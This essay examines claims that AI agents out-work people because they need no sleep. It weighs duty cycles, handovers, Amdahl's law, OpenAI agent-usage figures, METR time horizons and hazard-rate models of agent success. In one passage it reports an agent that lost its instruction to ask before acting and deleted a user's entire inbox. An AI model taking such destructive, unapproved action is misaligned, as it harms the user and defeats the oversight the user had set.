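# Continuous Operation of AI Systems Without Sleep, Fatigue or Aging

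## The claim that digital minds need no rest and do not grow old

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. The term covers artificial intelligence (AI) systems and uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains. Writers on the future of AI often argue that, apart from any difference in intelligence, digital minds have an advantage over people because they can work through the night, do not slow down after a long day, and do not decline with age.

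The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software. Under the hardware item on reliability, lifespan and sensors, he writes in a single sentence that a brain tires within hours of starting work and begins to decay permanently after some decades of subjective time, while "microprocessors are not subject to these limitations". Subjective time is time as the mind experiences it, so an upload running at ten times human speed would live through forty subjective years in four calendar years. Bostrom footnotes the nearby claim that neurons are less reliable than transistors, but gives no source for the claim about fatigue and decay.

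The comparison is also a little uneven, because it sets a whole brain against one component of a computer. It would be fairer to compare a tired accountant with an entire AI system doing accounts, including its chips, memory, power supply and software, and any change in its work after many hours. Engineers also have measurements that bear on whether microprocessors decay.

An earlier survey, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), covers the subject even more briefly and does not mention sleep or aging. It sorts the advantages into four groups: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation between copies, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. The self-improvement group includes mental fatigue, alongside procrastination, boredom and burnout, as a fault in human motivation that a digital mind might edit away. Sotala writes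 that a mind that never became bored or tired "would have a clear advantage over humans".

Bostrom attributes fatigue to hardware and Sotala attributes it to motivation, which leads to different predictions about uploads. If brains tire because of what they are made of, moving a mind onto a chip cures fatigue. If tiring is part of how a brain regulates its effort, a faithful upload would copy that too and would tire even on a processor that works perfectly. Sotala evidently expects uploads to tire, since the survey suggests two remedies: editing the emulated brain to remove the effects of fatigue, or repeatedly replacing the tired upload with a copy made when it was fresh.

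Both remedies come from Shulman (2010), *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which treats the second more fully. The operator saves the upload's state at regular intervals and finds the moment at which it worked best. For each short task, the operator starts a copy from that moment, deletes it when the task is done, and gives the computing power to the next fresh copy. If a job takes longer than the upload works at its best, the operator lets the upload learn what the job requires, saves it again, and splits the remaining work among copies of the new state. Shulman suggests that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. The copies still tire at the usual rate, but the operator deletes them before fatigue affects their work.

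Sotala claims only that an AI built from scratch "might not need to have boredom built into it". By the 2020s people were making the claim about AI in general, with much less hedging. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from June 2024, Shulman described a future AI model that is always working, with no sleep, holidays, schooling or retirement. In *LLM Coding Notes*, Karpathy (2026) wrote of programming tools already in use, "They never get tired, they never get demoralized".

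### The argument in three premises

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Brains lose working time, and quality of work, to sleep, fatigue and aging.
2. AI systems do not.
3. The time and quality saved become capability, meaning that the AI system can do more, or harder, things than it otherwise could.

The following sections examine each claim. Few people would dispute the broad outline of the first, but it assumes that the hours a brain spends asleep are lost. If sleep does work that any learning system needs, then some of that time is necessary upkeep, and an AI system might need its own form of it.

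Most of the argument's problems are in the second premise, because "AI systems" can mean chips, the software running on them, or an agent partway through a long job, and what is true of one may not be true of the others.

The third premise is easy to overlook. The calculation in Shulman's interview multiplies the 8,760 hours in a year by $100 an hour to get $876,000 in wages. This assumes that the last hour is worth as much as the first, which the next section examines. John Danaher, summarizing Sotala's survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), raises a more general doubt: a list of advantages does not establish much until someone shows that they are the right kind to support the conclusion. Never needing sleep would help a night watchman guard a building, but it would not help him design a better lock. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster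 Dwarkesh Patel goes further and argues that imagining AI as a very smart assistant who works around the clock misses the larger advantages, which come from copying and merging digital workers. Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay's picture of such firms is roughly right, but the objection does not depend on the details. Even if the extra hours are real, they could be a small part of AI's advantage.

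### What a language model keeps between sessions

Testing the second premise requires knowing how today's AI systems work. Most of the prominent ones run on a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its core is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure compares the model's predictions with real text, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made the error smaller, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then normally freeze the weights and put the model to use. To write an answer, the model predicts one short piece of text (a token), adds it to the text so far, and predicts again from the longer text.

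The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Everything in a session has to fit into it. According to Harvard Agentic Science, a guide to using AI agents in research, this includes the user's messages, the model's replies, any files the model reads, and its intermediate reasoning.

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result goes into the context window, where the model uses it to write the next command. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, thinks of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern", in an interview on which the programmer Willison (2025) comments, though Willison prefers a different definition. The comparison with an employee implies a memory of previous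 days, which a bare model lacks.

Why a model does not can be put in one line. Write *W* for the weights and *c* for the text in the context window. The probabilities that the model assigns to the next token are then a function of those two things alone:

*p* = *f*(*W*, *c*)

Running the model does not change *W*, so *W* stays exactly the same after a thousand hours of use. Because a new session also clears *c*, two sessions that open with the same text a year apart begin from the same probabilities. Their answers can still differ, since the program usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities. A day's work physically changes a person's brain, so the brain has no such starting point to return to.

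This is the strongest argument for the second premise, but it has two limits. The first is that an agent can change even if its model does not. Users of Anthropic's Claude models can keep a file of standing instructions that, according to Harvard Agentic Science, carries over to every new session. If an agent adds its own notes to such a file, its successor starts with a different *c*, and perhaps with the predecessor's mistakes.

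The other limit is memory. Agents on long projects must work in separate sessions, and "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened before. Such a project might be hard to manage even though its engineers were never tired.

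### Available, active, steady and lasting

People who say that AI can work around the clock tend to conflate four properties, but a system can have some of them without the others.

Availability is the share of all hours in which a system could work if asked. The duty cycle is the share in which it is actually working. The duty cycle cannot exceed availability and can be much lower. For example, an agent that finishes its task at two in the morning and waits until nine for a person to approve the result is available but idle for those seven hours.

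*Exponential Shift* (2025), a paper on the economics of automation, puts the duty cycle of human workers at 33% "due to rest and holidays" and describes digital labor as running nearly 24 hours a day, seven days a week. But a third of the year is 2,920 hours, or eight hours every day with no weekends or holidays off. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok gives a figure of about 1,800 hours a year for Americans today, which makes the duty cycle about 21%. Digital labor is available nearly all the time, but its duty cycle is that high only if there is always another task in the queue.

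Tabarrok's history also shows that biology explains little of how many hours people work. Americans worked close to 3,000 hours a year in 1870, a duty cycle of about 34%. Their hours have since fallen by roughly 40%, but the brain's need for rest did not grow that much in 150 years. By Tabarrok's rough estimate, sleep takes up 30% of a person's life, so about half of all hours today go to neither paid work nor sleep. The gap between the 1,800 hours a person works in a year and the 8,760 hours the year contains therefore reflects custom, law and preference as well as any limits of the brain.

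An agent that runs continuously may not work as well in hour 100 as in hour 1. Karpathy illustrates his remark that agents never tire with an agent that struggled for 30 minutes and then succeeded. This is good evidence of persistence over half an hour, but little evidence about a run lasting four days. By early 2026, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, coding agents had gained markedly in "long-term coherence and tenacity". A tenacious agent keeps working, but if it lacks the coherence to stay on its assigned task, it can spend a whole night building the wrong thing.

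An AI system can be fully available and still perform worse late in a session. Osmani writes that even a million-token window fills up, that performance declines well before it is full, and that a 24-hour run will not fit into any window developers have planned. An agent in hour 100 is therefore probably working from notes or a summary of the earlier hours. Anthropic's engineers also found that one of their models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they added resets, which end the session and start a fresh one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* presents this case as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated as models improve, so it should not count as a permanent defect.

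The best argument that digital minds can last for decades comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and does not depend on Bostrom's claim about microprocessors. Hinton points out that exactly the same digital model can run on physically different machines, which makes the model immortal, whatever happens to any one machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) contrasts this with low-power analog computers that would learn by exploiting the quirks of their own circuits. When such a machine fails, its knowledge is lost unless a younger machine has already learned to mimic its outputs, which Hinton calls a slow and painful process. A digital model can outlast its chips, provided someone keeps a copy of its weights and pays for new chips.

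### Fatigue, aging and the hazard rate

Engineers and actuaries judge whether something ages by how its hazard rate changes over time. The hazard rate is the chance that a thing fails in the next moment, given that it has not failed so far. This rate can rise, fall or stay constant.

A device's chance of failing can decrease with age. If a few phones in a new batch have a badly soldered joint, those phones mostly fail in the first weeks. A phone that survives those weeks is probably a sound one, so it is less likely to fail the next day than it was on its first day, even though no phone has improved.

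The chance of failure can stay constant over time, as with radioactive decay. An unstable atom that has existed for ten thousand years is exactly as likely to decay in the next year as an atom of the same kind that formed this morning. Something that fails this way does not age, but it may still not last long. With a 5% chance of failure each year, about half of any starting group will have failed after 14 years.

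The hazard rate can also rise. A twenty-year-old car is more likely to break down on tomorrow's drive than it was at two, because its parts have worn and rusted. For a machine, aging means a rising hazard rate. For a person or a program, the word also covers an ability that declines with total time in existence.

Fatigue is a decline that comes from time spent working and that rest reverses. An engine that overheats on a long climb recovers after an hour at the roadside, while an engine with worn pistons is no better after a month in the garage. By these definitions the first engine is fatigued and the second has aged. (What engineers call metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated load, counts as aging here, since leaving the metal alone does not close the cracks.)

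Bostrom's sentence covers both fatigue and aging, and each needs its own evidence. A chip that fails more often in its sixth year than in its second has aged, even if the model it was running moves to another chip within minutes and continues unchanged. An agent whose work gets worse over a long session is harder to classify. The decline is not strictly fatigue, because leaving the agent idle for eight hours would not change the text in its context window and so would not help. It is not aging either if a reset returns the agent to its starting state.

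## How much the extra working hours are worth

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time worker with a 40-hour week and two weeks off works about 2,000 of them. A system that worked every hour of the year would work 4.4 times as long, or 4.9 times as long using the 1,800 hours that Tabarrok gives for Americans today. Not needing sleep accounts for a factor of only 1.5, since a person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 5,840 hours a year. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from working through evenings, weekends and holidays.

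The gain from longer hours is also a one-off, because a day has only 24 hours, whereas the price of AI has been falling year after year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 1.5 times as much work of the same standard after about two months, and 4.4 times as much after about seven. A company that ran its agents only in office hours could make up for the lost nights and weekends by waiting seven months and then running more agents. Another year at that rate would cut the price 13-fold again, while running around the clock would still provide only 4.4 times as many hours as the office week. The comparison is rough, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones and the trend may not last.

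### Night shifts and handovers

Hospitals, power stations and police forces already work through the night. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or closer to five once they take holidays. An employer can therefore get round-the-clock work by paying four or five salaries. An AI agent's hours cost money too, so this employer should mostly care about the price and quality of each hour, and much less about whether one worker supplies them all.

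The remaining advantage is that one worker can carry on without handing over to another. Its value depends on how long it takes to pick up someone else's work. If each person on an eight-hour shift spends the first half hour finding out what the last one did, three shifts produce 22.5 hours of useful work a day. A worker who never stops produces 24, or about 7% more. If the work is a half-finished proof that takes four hours to understand, the three shifts produce only 12 hours of useful work, half as much as the continuous worker. This may be why companies staff reception desks at night but rarely pass a difficult piece of programming from one shift to the next.

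Handovers also cause mistakes, and the best-known evidence comes from hospitals. I-PASS is a routine for handing over patients in which the doctor going off duty covers a fixed list of points and the doctor coming on repeats back the main ones. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared error rates at nine hospitals before and after their trainee doctors learned the routine, across more than 10,000 admissions. Medical errors fell by roughly a quarter, and preventable harm fell by somewhat more. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients had simply become easier to treat. However, every hospital adopted the routine, so with no comparison group, other changes over the same months may have contributed. The study suggests that ordinary handovers lose important information, but it compared them only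 with better handovers, so it does not measure what would happen without any.

An agent that works in separate sessions has handovers too, and its notes might leave out as much as a hurried doctor does.

### Waiting for everything else

Longer hours shorten only the parts of a job that were waiting for the worker. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole job:

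speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the job's original time that the longer hours affect, and *s* is the factor by which they shorten that share. In a ten-week project, an agent might be able to do seven weeks of the work around the clock, while the other three weeks go to meetings, deliveries and waiting for a client. With *s* = 4.4, the seven weeks shrink to 1.6. The other three don't change, so the project takes 4.6 weeks, a speedup of about 2.2.

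An infinitely fast agent would still have to wait three weeks, which limits the speedup to 3.3. If the company instead reorganized the project so that the agent could also do two of those three weeks' work, *p* would rise to 0.9 and the speedup would be almost 3.3 with no change in the agent's speed. So once an agent works all hours, finding more work it can do without waiting is probably worth more than making it faster.

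The formula describes one project with a fixed list of steps. An agent with other projects in its queue can use the waiting time to work on those. But the waits can grow as agents produce more work that needs checking. The Information reported that many OpenAI engineers had gone from two or three code changes a day to more than ten. Each change sets off thousands of hours of automated tests, running in parallel on many computers, and the extra load caused outages in the systems that manage the company's code.

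Waiting for human approval can eliminate most of the extra hours. Suppose an agent needs a decision after every four hours of work, from a supervisor who is present from nine to five on weekdays and answers at once. The agent starts at 9 a.m., gets decisions at 1 p.m. and at 5 p.m., just as the supervisor is leaving, and stops at 9 p.m. It runs for 12 hours a day, or 60 of the 168 hours in a week. If the supervisor leaves five minutes early every day, the agent stops at 5 p.m. and runs for only 40 hours a week.

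The agent could run for longer if it needed decisions less often. It would have to go 16 hours without one to work through weeknights, and 64 hours to work through the weekend. Alternatively, the supervisor could answer outside working hours. In May 2026 OpenAI added its coding agent, Codex, to the ChatGPT phone app, which lets users review outputs and give approvals away from their desks (Axios, *OpenAI brings codex to your phone*, 2026). A supervisor who also approved work at 9 p.m., seven days a week, would raise the agent's week to 112 hours, but most of the gain would then depend on a person giving up evenings and weekends.

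### Longer hours, faster thinking and more copies

A model can work longer hours than a person, but it may also think faster, and a company can run many copies of it. Gains from speed and copying are easy to mistake for gains from longer hours. The table below shows how long a job that needs 160 hours of work at human speed takes if each step depends on the one before, and how long it takes if the job splits into ten independent parts.

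| Who does the job | Steps in sequence | Ten independent parts |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 40 hours a week | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| One agent at human speed, all hours | Just under 1 week | Just under 1 week |
| One agent at ten times human speed, 40 hours a week | 2 working days | 2 working days |
| Ten agents at human speed, 40 hours a week | 4 weeks | 2 working days |

A week has 168 hours, so working continuously can yield at most 4.2 times the output of a 40-hour week. Running faster or adding copies can increase output by more than that. Running around the clock is most useful when steps must be done in order, because extra copies don't help there. When the work can be divided, one agent running all week does about as much as four agents working 40 hours each.

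An agent's hour of work at night uses as much computing as the same hour by day, on chips that somebody has to buy and power. A person's night off costs the employer nothing extra, but an agent's night off frees its chips for other work, which a busy company usually has waiting. OpenAI reused computing in this way in August 2026, after it restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use agents, reports that for one kind of training and experiment, the computing that went to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but work on other models took up about 85% of what this released.

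If the chips would be busy anyway, running one agent all night adds little to the total work done. It changes which work gets done and lets a long sequential job finish sooner.

### What OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays count

The same OpenAI account, published in September 2026, has some of the most detailed figures on how much agents run in practice. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every eight-hour workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

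The figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday adds up the running time of all the agents, so four agents running at once for an hour count as four hours. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) calculates that this equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, and notes that the total includes subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its task. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and says that its data cover most but not all of their agent use.

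At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. Dividing the $600 by 24.8 hours would not give the price of an agent-hour, because the $600 is for the median researcher, while the running time is a total for the whole organization, which the heaviest users probably dominate.

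People had also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Those hours are an estimate of how long a person would take, and the agents may have needed much more or much less time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes them as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, and describes the 3.1 workdays as "research output". OpenAI measured neither how long the agents took on those tasks nor how much research they produced. An agent that works for six hours adds six hours to the total whether it finds the right approach or spends the time on a wrong one.

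OpenAI reports signs of greater output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and researchers asked for less help in one of the main internal support channels. But the company's supply of computing had also grown, which by itself would allow more experiments. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate, which correspond to the (1 − *p*) term in Amdahl's law, will take up more of the researchers' time.

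The figure of 3.1, or 24.8 agent hours per researcher for each eight-hour working day, could come from one agent running 24 hours a day or from several running at once during office hours. One agent running all day would give a ratio of 3, and four agents running side by side for 6.2 hours each would give 3.1. OpenAI's total does not show how much of the running happened at night, so the total alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The company does say that researchers use agents throughout the day and often have several sessions going at once, which favors the second explanation.

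By October, running time had risen to an average of 5.7 agent-workdays, or 45.6 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers an update that OpenAI published in November. Some agents surely ran overnight, but one agent can run for at most 24 hours a day, so researchers could not have reached this average without running copies in parallel. More than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

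Median use reached $2,400 a day in October, four times the August figure, while average running time had not quite doubled. This fits with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which measured use at list prices. The exact gap means little because it compares a median with an average, but each hour of running had probably become more expensive.

The November update gives indirect evidence of what this running time is worth. In its survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that were an exactly fair exchange, six people with agents would do the work of ten without, making each about 1.7 times as productive. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reached a similar number for a different company using a different method. It found that Anthropic's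 models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Both numbers are far below 5.7, though the first is based on opinion and the second did not come from a controlled experiment.

### Which work can go on overnight

Unsupervised hours are useful only if the agent can work without help, and agents have quickly become better at this. The Rundown AI reports that the share of tasks agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise these figures even if the agents hadn't changed. At the October rates, a researcher who left ten of the four-to-eight-hour tasks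 running overnight could expect three or four to be finished by morning.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (the running of finished models). Checking training runs is well suited to night work because a run continues whether or not anyone is awake. If it goes wrong at 3 a.m., faster agents or more of them would not help if they all stopped at 5 p.m. A person on a night shift could also do the checks, but would spend most of the night waiting.

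Companies are now designing products for this kind of work. In August 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex. The agent would keep working and setting itself follow-up tasks until the user put it to sleep, according to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). The existing modes stop after some minutes or hours even if the task is unfinished, and OpenAI confirmed the test but had no immediate plans for a release, according to *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Microsoft has announced an always-on agent and Meta is reportedly developing one, according to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*.

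Persistent mode would run intermittently. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's public code, describes a loop in which the agent wakes every one to three minutes, checks for changes, acts if needed, and goes back to sleep. When progress is slow, it waits longer between checks. Before each sleep it writes down its goal, the task's current state, what would count as finished, and when it will next check. The analysis recommends the mode for tasks with about one minute of work for every ten minutes of waiting, such as monitoring tests of a new version of a program. An agent doing such a task is available at all hours but works only about 9% of the time.

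The mode would not remove the need for approvals either. Under the instructions in the code, running persistently does not widen what the agent may do, so it has to stop and ask before going further. It also may not end a monitoring task on its own, so the cost of such a task has no natural limit. Because the agent decides how often to check, the user cannot easily predict the bill.

Other always-on agents were already in use by early 2026. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) collected accounts from people who had tried them. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote of waking to find that his agent had done eight hours of work, including three draft project plans and a travel booking. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had a worse experience with OpenClaw, an agent program she ran on a home computer. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox,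 but when she gave it her real one, it lost her instruction to ask before acting and deleted everything. She had to run to the computer to stop it, which nobody would have done if she had been asleep.

Diamandis's count of working hours doesn't measure how much of the work he could use without checking. Shyamal Anadkat, formerly an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If any error spoiled the run, only 36% of runs would succeed. With 99% accuracy, 82% of 20-step runs would succeed, but only 37% of 100-step runs would. A night's work may take far more than 20 steps. Real agents do better because they detect and correct some of their errors, and they have improved since Anadkat spoke in February. But longer unattended runs still give errors more time to build up before anyone sees them.

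Many of the early users dealt with this by checking logs and reviewing outputs while the agents ran. The investor Nikunj Kothari described a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents. Those hours of supervision do not appear on the computing bill, but they reduce what the agents' extra hours are worth.

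## Fatigue in people and whether AI agents show anything like it

People's work gets worse the longer they keep at it, even when the work is easy. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test for the Royal Air Force to find out how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Every few minutes it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after each half hour stayed close to their early accuracy.

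Short sleep does similar damage over days. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) assigned 48 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, or to three days with no sleep at all. In one test, participants pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared, and any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. Among those allowed four or six hours, lapses kept increasing throughout the two weeks, until they were doing as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. Their ratings of how sleepy they felt rose much less, so they seem not to have noticed most of the decline.

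Fatigue also limits what anyone gains from a longer working week. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), the economist John Pencavel studied the records of British munitions workers, most of them women, from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. This was repetitive factory work, and nobody assigned the hours at random, so the thresholds may not apply to office work. An agent that runs for all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as many hours as a person who works 40, and 2.4 times as many as a person who works 70. If the last 14 of those 70 hours added nothing, the agent would have 3 times as many useful hours as the person, provided its own hours were all equally good.

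### Two explanations of mental fatigue

One explanation for fatigue is that hard thinking uses something up or leaves waste behind. In *A Neuro-metabolic Account of Why Daylong Cognitive Work Alters the Control of Economic Decisions* (Wiehler et al., 2022), two groups spent about six hours on harder or easier versions of the same mental tasks. By the end, the group with the harder versions had more glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use for signaling, in a region involved in deliberate control. That group had also become more inclined to choose rewards that came sooner or took less effort. The researchers suggest that the brain cuts back on effortful control to stop glutamate from building up. The study found that the two changes happened together, but it did not show that one caused the other.

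Kurzban and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, argue that the feeling of effort is the brain's estimate of what it gives up by staying on a task. Attention and working memory can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them on one task means giving up others. Someone watching a dial for two hours could be thinking about more valuable things, and the estimate rises until their attention wanders. This account does not require any mental resource to run out.

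Mackworth's experiments offer some support for this. In one variation, volunteers received a telephone call halfway through the session asking them to try harder, and their accuracy recovered for a while. The call could not have removed glutamate, but it could have made the task seem more important. The first explanation could still hold if people keep something in reserve and the call persuaded them to use it. Both explanations may be partly right.

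If human fatigue comes from a resource that runs down, an AI agent would need such a resource to tire. If it comes from weighing a task against other uses of attention, an agent might never tire because nothing competes with its task.

### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known data on agents and long tasks come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would take on a task that the agent has an even chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time.

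The name "time horizon" is misleading, because a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the agent can work. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task might take an agent two or three hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the curve does not use the agent's running time. METR counts work as one long task only if it is coherent and cannot easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

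In January 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes and that the longest horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. Its suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had estimated rather than measured the human time for 26 of them. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

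The individual horizons also depend on the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake in its curve fitting cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

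METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the models as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The models remain weaker where success depends on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the new tasks was to design evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff did not find any of the results useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

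### Ord's half-life and the curve that replaced it

An agent succeeds less often on longer tasks, and the way its success rate falls might show whether it tires. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of failure, the success rate would fall by the same proportion with each extra hour of task length. If the agent tired, the risk would rise as the task went on, and its success rate would fall faster.

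The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that the risk is constant. Write *S*(*t*) for the chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *T* for the agent's 50% horizon. Then:

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The formula fitted agents about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

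The assumption of constant risk did not fit people. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would give them a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.)

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed his mind about agents too, because of a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long parts last:

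*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*L*)^*k*)

Here *L* stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and *k* determines how the hazard rate changes. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for an old car, and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord was persuaded because *k* was below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point, while *k* hardly changed.

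The chance of success on a task *m* times as long as the 50% horizon is (1/2)^(*m*^*k*). The table compares three workers with the same 50% horizon and different values of *k*.

| Length of task | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 times the 50% horizon | Under 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

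A low *k* therefore raises the success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes if *k* is 1 and about 37 seconds if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer, so Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are very uncertain.

### Why a falling hazard does not rule out fatigue

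Hamilton's result is based on success rates for short tasks and for different, longer tasks. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, agents could be improving as they work, which would favor continuous operation. The result doesn't establish this, because nobody compared the same agent's performance in its first and fifth hours.

An average failure rate across different tasks can fall over time even when the rate for each task is constant, because runs on harder tasks tend to fail sooner and drop out of the average. A batch of phones seems to become more reliable for the same reason once the badly soldered ones have failed. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 runs, half on hard tasks, where it fails at a constant rate of 0.5 an hour, and half on easy ones, where the rate is 0.05. The average rate at the start is 0.275. After four hours, about 68 of the hard runs and 409 of the easy ones are still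 going, so the average rate among them is about 0.11, less than half the starting rate.

The agent could even have been getting worse. If the failure rate in every run doubled over those four hours, the average failure rate would still fall, from 0.275 to about 0.16, because so few of the hard runs would be left. A *k* below 1 is therefore compatible with agents that improve, stay the same or tire.

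Ord raised the possibility of such a mixture in the original essay, and METR's data suggest the effect is large. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64. Most of the variation must therefore come from differences between the tasks.

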